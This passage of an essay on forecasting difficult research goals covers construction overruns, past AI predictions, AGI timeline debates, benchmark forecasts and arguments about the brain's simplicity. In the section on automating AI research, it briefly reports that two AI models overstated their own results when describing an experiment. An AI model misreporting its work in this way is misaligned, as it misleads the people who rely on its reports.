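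For a new World Bank hydropower dam, the 43 similar dams are a closer match than Flyvbjerg's larger group. Their cost figure is probably the better guide, but their benefit figure deserves less trust because part of it may reflect past fuel prices that will not recur. If the corrected cost of $1.52 billion is right, benefits would have to exceed the forecast by 27% for the dam to break even, and the planners could look for a specific reason to expect that much.

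### Fixed plans and open goals

Hirschman thought the Hiding Hand works only if the people in charge are thoroughly "caught" by the time trouble appears. He compared two British colonial schemes in East Africa that ran into similar financial difficulties. The managers of the Groundnut Scheme gave up after a few years. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda was much harder to abandon, so when the expected industrial customers did not come, the electricity board built transmission lines to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns. Demand for its power eventually became sufficient, though Hirschman added that this did not prove the station had been a good investment.

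Builders commit to a route early. Once a company has started a tunnel, it has to deal with the rock in that mountain, even if there is a better site elsewhere. Even computing projects, which are among the easiest to stop, have an estimated abandonment rate of only 9%. Research is seldom tied to a single route in this way. If one treatment for a disease fails, other laboratories can continue with different ones, and the disease may still become curable on time. The record of construction is therefore a good guide to whether a particular laboratory will finish its programme within budget, but a much weaker guide to whether anyone will reach the goal by any route.

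Construction leaves less room for simplifications than research does, because planners usually choose methods that others have already used. In research, a single discovery can make most of the planned work unnecessary, so applying the average rail or dam overrun to a research goal could make a forecast too pessimistic.

Using this record to forecast research could also make the forecast too optimistic. Flyvbjerg's collection contains finished projects, nearly all of which used technology that already worked. Engineers know that a railway can work, even if it costs twice as much as planned and carries half the passengers. A research goal may turn out to be impossible, and average overruns don't account for that risk.

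## The record of forecasts about artificial intelligence

Researchers began forecasting thinking machines in the 1950s, when nobody knew how to build one, so the record of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) may be a better guide to other hard research goals than the record for railways and dams. Many of the forecast dates have passed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions, including one from experts who expected few obstacles and one from an outsider who expected a great many.

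### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months trying to work out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that then only people could solve, and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these within the summer. They based the plan on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

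Armstrong and colleagues think that few predictions as plausible as those made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference have turned out so wrong. The organisers included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and the founder of information theory. They knew that trying every possibility would be too slow, and that everyday language does not behave like a formal one. Computers could already do calculations that took people years of training, so understanding a simple sentence did not look harder. It turned out to be far harder, as did many other things that people do without effort. The IBM computer also had only about nine kilobytes of memory, so the plan assumed that a machine could manage with a tiny fraction of the brain's capacity.

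Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked artificial intelligence research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment, and he expected the optimism of the 1960s to end the same way. It did end in disappointment, largely for the reasons he gave. People use context to resolve the ambiguity of sentences and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, and the programs of the time could do neither.

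But Dreyfus went further, suggesting that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought they would eventually need machines that were not digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. They now converse in ordinary language, and in 2026 they found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

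The Dartmouth organisers expected somebody to describe intelligence precisely, and they overlooked how hard that would be. Dreyfus saw that obstacle but overlooked a simplification. Today's systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, so nobody has to write the description. Anyone comparing the two forecasts in 1985 would have preferred Dreyfus's. In 2026 the organisers look right that machines could do these things, though wrong by decades about how long it would take.

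Famous predictions are a poor sample for the same reason that Clarke's sample is. Armstrong and colleagues also used a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for AI as capable as a person. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. The experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. If forecasters had been learning how far away the goal was, the predicted wait should have shrunk over the decades.

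### The history each side cites

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly to different readings of the history of technology. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics".

| Camp | History it cites | History it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Moore's law; new technologies that take over as old ones level off | Older forecasts of runaway progress; the rising cost of each advance |
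| Skeptics | Growth that levels off; falling output per researcher; slower growth in economic productivity | Growth that passed its predicted ceiling; progress that stayed steady because more people worked on it |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transformationalists treat it as a model for technology in general. They say a single technology may level off, but a better one then takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. They seldom mention the historian Henry Adams, who made a similar argument from how quickly coal production doubled. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

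The physicist Theodore Modis, a prominent sceptic, argues that growth under competition follows an *S-curve*, which rises steeply and then flattens as it approaches a limit. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72% of people. Use in the United States is now around 92%. Modis had presented the 72% figure as a rough idea, but the error shows how hard it is to find a ceiling from early data.

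Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another grows at almost the same rate at first but can never exceed 1,000.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two differ by 3%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore draw very different curves that both fit the same data.

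The sceptics' best evidence is economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This does not show that progress will slow, because total output stays the same if the number of researchers doubles over the same period. Chips, for example, improved steadily for decades while the research effort behind them grew. The number of human scientists cannot keep doubling for ever, but AI that did research could add to the effort very quickly, so whether the effort can keep growing depends partly on the forecast in dispute.

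Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. They say that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that a machine can be intelligent, that history follows a stable pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The third condition is stronger than necessary, because growth only has to last until AGI is reached and could stop the following year. Christiano similarly objected to the ten required events in the forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

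They also suggest that such questions may never have full answers. That may be true of the whole course of technology, but a forecast with a date and a clear test will eventually prove right or wrong.

### Hofstadter's law and three forecasts

*AI Timelines*, published by Habryka in 2023, is a long written conversation among Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question of when advanced AI would arrive. They estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in which AI improved very quickly, and all three said how each stage, if it happened, would change their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027.

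| | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for 99% of remote jobs | 4 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Chance of AGI by 2027 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| The same, if AI had reportedly doubled the output of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| The same, if AI did nearly all of a company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil raised his estimate from 30% to 95% because he took the last stage to mean AI running almost the whole company. He said he would raise it much less if AI did only the research.

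The others thought Kokotajlo's four-year forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected. Kokotajlo was willing to add about three years for unexpected difficulties. The reply was that such an allowance should normally multiply the whole forecast, which makes a big difference when the forecast is long.

Kokotajlo answered that Hofstadter's law is the planning fallacy, and applies when somebody imagines a series of steps and adds up the time, not when somebody extends a trend. He said that nobody looks at a graph of Moore's law and halves the slope because projects usually run late.

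This is a good argument about computing power, but only part of his forecast extrapolated a trend. The rest depended on judgments about what AI could do with more computing power and how long companies would take to turn it into a reliable worker. Kokotajlo accepted some of this. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and said 2027. He also admitted that he had committed the planning fallacy in an earlier forecast by assuming that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest path, when none had.

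Cotra argued that uncertainty about any part of a plan mostly pushes a short forecast later. If someone expects to reach a goal in four years, a pleasant surprise can bring it forward by four years at most, while an obstacle can delay it by decades. She thought this applied less to a twenty-year forecast, since large changes across a whole society often happen in twenty years but seldom in four.

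Erdil's doubt was more general. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He found it plausible that they were all missing something important, even though anything they could name was unlikely to be it. That is a reasonable way to allow for undiscovered obstacles. But the model might also have missed a simplification, and he found large advances in software a much less convincing route to AGI.

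A commenter on the dialogue had worked on civil engineering and consumer products, where surprises were mostly obstacles, but thought that surprises in computer chips and solar panels seemed evenly balanced or even mostly helpful. Another participant attributed the difference to the method of forecasting, because builders plan steps while people forecasting solar power extend a graph. This participant also thought that unknown factors should lead forecasters to give more probability to both early and late dates, and that many people wrongly add it only to late ones.

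The fields themselves probably also differ, because a chip company can drop an improvement that fails, while a builder is tied to one site. The records differ too, since a construction record follows one project whether it goes well or badly, while a graph of Moore's law usually shows the best chips that any company made. Companies that ran into trouble disappear from the graph, so the obstacles they met barely affect it.

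### Why a trend already includes past surprises

Suppose a technology has to improve by 90 points to reach some goal. Each year, planned work has added 10 points, unexpected obstacles have taken away 4, and unexpected simplifications have added 3. The technology has therefore improved by 9 points a year, and if that trend continues, it will reach the goal in ten years.

A planner who counts only the planned work will expect nine years and should add time for surprises. A forecaster who extends the trend has already included them. If that forecaster halves the slope to be safe, the forecast becomes twenty years. For that to be correct with the same planned work and simplifications, obstacles would have to take away 8.5 points a year, more than twice as much as before. A forecaster may have evidence for such an increase, but the general belief that things usually take longer is not enough to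 justify it.

Trends are most reliable when progress comes from many small, unrelated surprises. If a hundred such surprises are each equally likely to add or subtract one point, the total will usually be within about ten points of zero, but a single surprise that is equally likely to add or subtract a hundred points always moves the total by a hundred.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, which is progress from hard work and resources, from *insight*, which needs a new idea. They attribute the steadiness of Moore's law to the combined grind of engineers in many fields. They chose solving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a goal that needs insight and whose date is therefore almost impossible to predict.

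### Biological anchors and one bad estimate

In 2020, Cotra published the best-known forecast based on a trend. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then when somebody could afford it. The first estimate used *biological anchors*, which are comparisons with nature. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which had performed about 10⁴⁵ calculations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had taken about 10²³. Her median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

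Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lets a company get the same result with less computation. She assumed about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. She expected *effective computation*, which combines better methods with more computation, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

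The effect is easiest to see with constant rates, which Cotra's full model did not assume. She was dealing with a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase.

| Assumption | Growth each year | Time to grow a trillion times |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| As measured | 10.7 times | 12 years |

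Correcting this assumption removes most of the error. Her anchors drew much of the criticism but mattered far less. Alexander says that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible one would barely change the date.

The mistake had two parts. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, equivalent to progress of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can aim directly at a simple test but not at an AI that nobody has built, and because such an AI might require progress on several separate problems. Kokotajlo later advised against slowing a trend in this way to allow for extra difficulties. Without that adjustment, the 22 years in the table would have been 18. The choice of trend was the larger part of the mistake, since later research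 found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 program.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that a complicated forecast depended on a few rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, correctly argued in 2022 that progress would be faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of the most important quantities. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

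Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Cotra was forecasting, so the retrospective cannot settle whether her estimate of the 2050s was wrong. A reviewer who put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model got 2030, but that is another forecast. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available, and that most of her other assumptions had held up. Alexander's explanation fits the details better, though neither can be tested now.

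### Forecasts with scores

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to judge. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four tests by June 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares another group's median forecasts with the results for the end of 2025.

| Test | Date | Forecast | Result |
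|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school to professional exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Fixing real software problems | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
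| Simple tasks on a computer | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and within a year it had almost reached the level the forecasters expected for 2025. They had considered such a high score so soon extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had thought even their forecast surprisingly optimistic. The researchers who made the test had warned that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, so large gains would need better methods. They were right, and better methods arrived almost at once. Google's Minerva model had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the answer that came up most often in many attempts.

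The prizes were small, and the website prevented some forecasters from giving as wide a range as they wanted. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 score was already higher than the group thought likely for 2026.

Forecasters can learn from such mistakes. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year, and both results were close to the middle of his range, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Most of the 2025 forecasts were also fairly good, though the one for software was too high.

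*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The first big surprise on MATH came a year after the analysis.

More recent forecasts have again been too slow. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's January prediction of how far AI's *time horizon* would rise during the year looked clearly too low by early March. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. One participant in the discussion that Habryka published recalled in early 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every 200 days for several years. It was about an hour in March 2025, so extending the trend gives about eight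 hours for November 2026. In that month METR, the group that measures it, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but even a forecaster who extended the trend with no allowance for obstacles would have been too pessimistic.

Experts have also moved their long-range forecasts a great deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. In that one year, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A forecaster without bias should expect to move a date later about as often as earlier, so a long series of moves to earlier dates would suggest that the original forecasts were too pessimistic, but two surveys show only one such move. Sarma and colleagues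 also report that the wording of a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is about the size of the shift between the two surveys.

### Forecasts that came too early

People have often expected AI to spread into ordinary life faster than it did. After the 2023 dialogue, Cotra found that AI had improved on tests of programming and similar work about twice as fast as she had expected. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use, but by early 2025 there wasn't one.

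At that point, Erdil had mostly erred by expecting progress to be slower than it was. He had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it reached that standard in less than two. He shortened his forecast for remote jobs only from 40 years to 30, because he thought AI's ability to stay on course through long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

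Some forecasts came true later than predicted. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the yearly report's own forecasts, says that its mistakes were more often about timing than direction. It still counts a forecast as wrong if it comes true late, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2018 the report predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

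People can disagree about whether a forecast succeeded if they don't agree beforehand on how to score it. Cotra thought the roboticist Hans Moravec looked very good in hindsight, because he had expected AI to become impressive once computers were powerful enough. As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that machines would match the brain by about 2010. Erdil pointed out that if this happened in 2037 instead, the wait would have been about twice as long as Moravec expected. Forecasters also score themselves generously. Reviews that the inventor Ray Kurzweil commissioned found at least 86% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 correct, while nine volunteers recruited for an independent check put the figure at 42%.

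### From test scores to paid work

The forecasters in the 2023 dialogue disagreed about paid work, which is harder to measure than answers to exam questions. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

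This progress is much faster than most pessimists would have expected, and it weakens the argument that AI improves only on artificial tests. It does not show when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs, because a job involves more than a series of separate projects, and AI has probably completed the easier projects first. Two other leading models scored only about 21%, so the latest figure is high because of a single system.

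The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept rising at that rate, the index would reach 99% in the middle of 2028, between the dates that Kokotajlo and Cotra gave for jobs. This projection does not deserve much confidence, because two measurements cannot show whether the odds will keep rising at that rate, and the last few projects may need abilities that the earlier ones did not.

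Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines also rely on AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI tested part of this idea in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

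OpenAI published its 372 mathematical results in about the same week as this failure. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that a computer can check a proof, while a researcher has to test a training method through expensive experiments with unclear results. The Epoch AI test covered only one method, and stronger models may soon pass it. But it is fair evidence that inventing methods was still an obstacle in 2026, even while scores on checkable tasks were rising quickly.

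### When a trend stops helping

Sometimes a forecaster has a specific reason to expect a trend to slow. Cotra expected the cost of training a single AI model to reach tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, companies would have to wait for new factories and data centres instead of just spending more on existing chips. She estimated only about a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive before that point.

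By Alexander's figures, effective computation has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, because computing power has grown 3.6-fold and the efficiency of methods 3-fold. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in 2.9 years. If a limit slowed the growth of computing power to 1.4-fold a year while methods kept improving at the same pace, a thousandfold increase would take 4.8 years. It could take even longer, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

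A trend may also measure the wrong thing. Forecasters can use a graph of computing power to predict when companies will have a certain amount of it, but not how much they need for AGI. They have to guess that amount separately, so Erdil could accept most of the trend and still give a median of 40 years. A trend in test scores has the same weakness if people care about products or jobs.

A trend that has never stopped doesn't show what a blocking discovery would look like, because people overcame every obstacle in its past. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events that have not happened yet, gives a rough idea of the risk. It assumes that, before the trend began, every possible yearly chance of a break was equally likely. If a trend has lasted *n* years without a break, the chance that it lasts another *m* years is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of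 lasting ten more years is 52% for a trend that has lasted ten years and 84% for one that has lasted fifty.

The starting assumption is as questionable as any other appeal to indifference, and the formula can't be used to predict whether a break would slow progress or speed it up. Alexander counts two clear breaks in the trends he examined. Training computation began growing faster around 2010, and the time horizon began rising faster around 2024. A forecaster who had allowed only for slowdowns would have been wrong both times.

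## Whether the brain is organised simply

Nobody yet knows whether the brain has a simple design, so forecasts about it are harder to check than forecasts about artificial intelligence. Optimists and pessimists both cite the brain as evidence, and sometimes they cite the same number.

The brain could be simple in that it has a few repeated circuits, a few learning rules, or a short description from which the rest develops. Each of these can be true without the others. Identical circuits could follow several different learning rules. A short program can print the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating pattern, so a short description need not produce repeated parts.

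A repetitive structure isn't necessarily easy to understand either. The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement and contains about four-fifths of a person's neurons. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), the biologist PZ Myers quotes Ray Kurzweil's description of it as a module of four types of neurons, repeated about ten billion times. Anatomists had worked out the module's main wiring by 1967, and in 1969 David Marr published a theory of how it learns, but researchers still disagree about what it computes.

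### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people would transform human life. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. The software for such machines could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

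One of their main reasons was what they called the *complexity brake*: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more they find that needs explaining. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular rows, but evolution and the environment have shaped each part and circuit of the brain separately, according to a passage the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. They also argued that a complete map of the brain would not be enough to show how it works, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy does not show a programmer how the parts work together in flight (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*).

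Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. According to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he called it "simply impossible" for every circuit to be unique, because the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome contains only tens of millions. He concluded that the brain must be full of repetition, with about a billion similar pattern-recognising circuits in the cortex, its folded outer sheet.

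This reply shows less than Kurzweil thought. It rules out a genome that specifies every connection separately, but Allen and Greaves's argument did not depend on one. If the genome's 25 million bytes for the brain were divided equally among a thousand specialised structures, each would get 25,000 bytes, or about ten pages of text, which is plenty for each to have a different design. Allen and Greaves also mentioned the environment, and experience can make every circuit different without using any of those bytes.

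The complexity brake is weak evidence too. A scientist with a better microscope will see more detail whether the brain is organised simply or not, so finding more detail hardly helps to settle the question. Allen and Greaves included two possible simplifications in their list of unpredictable advances. These were the discovery that parts of the cortex are arranged in columns and the discovery of *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection after heavy use. A commenter on Kling's post pointed out that the world had seemed hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Newton did both, since his law of gravity explained the tides and the motion of the planets, but mathematicians struggled to work out how just three bodies would move under it.

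Aaronson made a broader case for undiscovered obstacles in the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He could not say what discovery might make copying a brain into a computer look foolish, but he thought such a discovery was more likely the more distant the goal. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was hard. He argued that people understand stars well enough to know that nobody will find an easy way to make one from hydrogen, but they do not understand intelligence that well. The reply is fair, but people who understand intelligence too poorly to rule out an easy way to build it cannot rule out Aaronson's obstacle either.

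### What the genome has room for

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would take 3.6 million billion bits, or 450 terabytes, which is 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

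The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes nearly the same calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), using 100 billion neurons and 37 bits per connection. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which shortens the list, but not by enough. If every neuron chose its targets from only the nearest 10,000 cells, the list would still take about 170 terabytes.

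The mismatch depends on the size of the brain.

| Animal | Genome can hold | List of the wiring | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 25 megabytes | 0.01 megabytes | 0.0005 |
| Fruit fly | 45 megabytes | 210 megabytes | 5 |
| Mouse | 0.7 gigabytes | 10 terabytes | 15,000 |
| Human | 0.75 gigabytes | 450 terabytes | 600,000 |

The worm's figures come from Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, and the mouse's 10 terabytes from *Constructive connectomics*. The worm could inherit a complete list of its connections, but larger animals must instead inherit rules for growing theirs.

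A simple model shows how such rules save space. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, the wiring depends on which genes are on in each neuron and which genes' products attract each other. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, a full table of connections has a million entries. A table of which genes are on in each neuron has 20,000, and a table of which products attract each other has 400, so the two together are 49 times smaller. With 86 billion neurons, even the table of active genes would be far too big for the genome. But *Constructive connectomics* suggests that cells need not inherit that table, because they can acquire their identities by dividing. Each cell resembles its parent, so the family tree leaves gradual chemical differences across the brain that growing nerve fibres can follow.

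Kurzweil wanted a much smaller figure than 0.75 gigabytes. He gave 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and 30 to 100 million in his 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, which also calls the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the brain. By 2010 he had settled on 50 million bytes after lossless compression, half of them for the brain. The method does not work, because the best lossless compression shrinks the human genome by only about a fifth. The 50 million figure may still be about right, because by one estimate natural selection preserves only about 8% of the genome's sequence, and 8% of 0.75 gigabytes is 60 million bytes.

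Pessimists can use the same mismatch. *Lost in translation* calls it an "information chasm" and concludes that much of the brain's working structure must differ from one person to the next, because the genome cannot specify it. If so, a researcher who fully explained one person's brain would still have a lot to learn about another's. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a short rule can generate a huge pattern that is the same every time, as the program for pi does. But chance and experience do affect brains as they grow, so they probably supply some of the missing information, and some of the wiring is probably repetitive. The calculation doesn't show how much of the mismatch each explains.

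### Why a short recipe can be hard to read

Biologists responded quickly to Kurzweil's estimate. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers denied that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools and bits of conditional logic, and that the brain develops as cells interact in ways biologists barely understand. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that the two men agreed on this and disagreed only about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity.

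The genome limits the length of the inherited description, but the result of a short description can still be hard to predict. A gene for a typical protein of 300 amino acids takes up 900 base pairs, or 225 bytes. Biologists could read such genes from the 1970s, but nobody could reliably predict the shape into which the protein would fold until 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so after training on about 170,000 known structures. A gene can be so short because the protein folds according to the laws of chemistry, which the gene doesn't have to encode. Anyone who wants to predict the shape has to calculate the effects of those laws or find a way around the calculation.

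Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, apply this to the whole body. They reject the popular idea of the genome as a blueprint, because parts of the genome do not correspond to parts of the animal in the way that parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. They prefer a comparison with a type of artificial network that compresses pictures of horses into a few numbers and then expands those numbers into new pictures of horses. The numbers mean little without the half of the network that expands them. In an animal, the embryo does the expanding. It has to build its own machinery as it develops, and each round of cell division changes which parts of the genome the cells can use.

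A short description is a real but limited kind of simplicity. A researcher with the whole genome would also need to know how an embryo develops from it, and describing that process may take much more information than the genome contains. AlphaFold gives optimists some encouragement because it got around one such difficulty, predicting protein structures without tracing the folding step by step.

### Turing's wager

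In his paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing (1950) responded to the argument that people can't be machines because no set of laws governs what they do. He said that nobody is ever in a position to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." To show how hard such laws can be to find from behaviour alone, he described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it answered with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study its answers and predict a new one.

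Turing mentioned a thousand years as a reasonable time for working out a machine's behaviour by watching it, if that could be done at all. A thousand years would allow about 16 billion questions at two seconds each, less than 0.0002% of the possible ones.

Some researchers have since turned this into an argument about neuroscience, which they call *Turing's wager*. It holds that a full mathematical description of a mind could take well over a thousand years. Defending the wager in 2017, they argued that even the Manchester program, which had one input, could have more candidate descriptions than the observable universe has atoms, and that the brain has tens of thousands of inputs. Better scanners and faster computers, they said, would rule out too few candidates to matter. They still thought modelling the brain was worthwhile, provided that researchers concentrated on medical uses or on general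 principles that would shorten the search.

The number of candidate descriptions is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right one. The same is true in P versus NP, where some problems with astronomically many possible answers have fast solutions. Scientists seldom test descriptions one at a time. Anyone allowed to open the Manchester computer could have read the program from its memory. Neuroscientists can open the brain, though they can't yet read most of what they find. The wager is a good argument against trying to learn how the brain works from behaviour alone, but hardly anyone proposes doing that.

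Turing hoped that the brain would turn out to be simple. Later in the same paper, he compares a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hopes there is so little mechanism that programmers could easily imitate it and then educate the result.

### Is the cortex the same everywhere?

In 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex contains the same basic circuit and that the parts differ mainly in the signals they receive. Under a microscope the areas look alike, with similar types of cell in about six layers. In 1980 a team at Oxford counted the neurons in narrow strips through the cortex of five species, from mice to people. They found about 110 per strip in almost every area they counted. The main visual area of monkeys and people had more than twice as many.

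Later work found more variation. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies threefold among primates. Areas of the cortex also differ from one another. One of the six layers is thick in the visual cortex and hard to find in the motor cortex, and a typical neuron at the front of a monkey's brain receives more than ten times as many connections as one in its main visual area. Zador says that the wiring for sight and for hearing is quite similar, but he treats the shared circuit as a hypothesis. Researchers have not agreed where one copy of it would end and the next begin. Kurzweil wrote of a billion circuits in 2011, and the science writer Matt Ridley later wrote of about 300 million.

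Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested Mountcastle's idea by rewiring ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. Surgeons removed some of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut off the sound signals to the relay station that supplies the auditory cortex. The fibres from the eyes grew into that relay station instead, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes. In 2000 the laboratory reported that many cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells also formed a similar map of these angles, though a less orderly one.

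A second experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. The researchers rewired only one side of each brain, then trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light on the normal side. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light rather than the one for sound.

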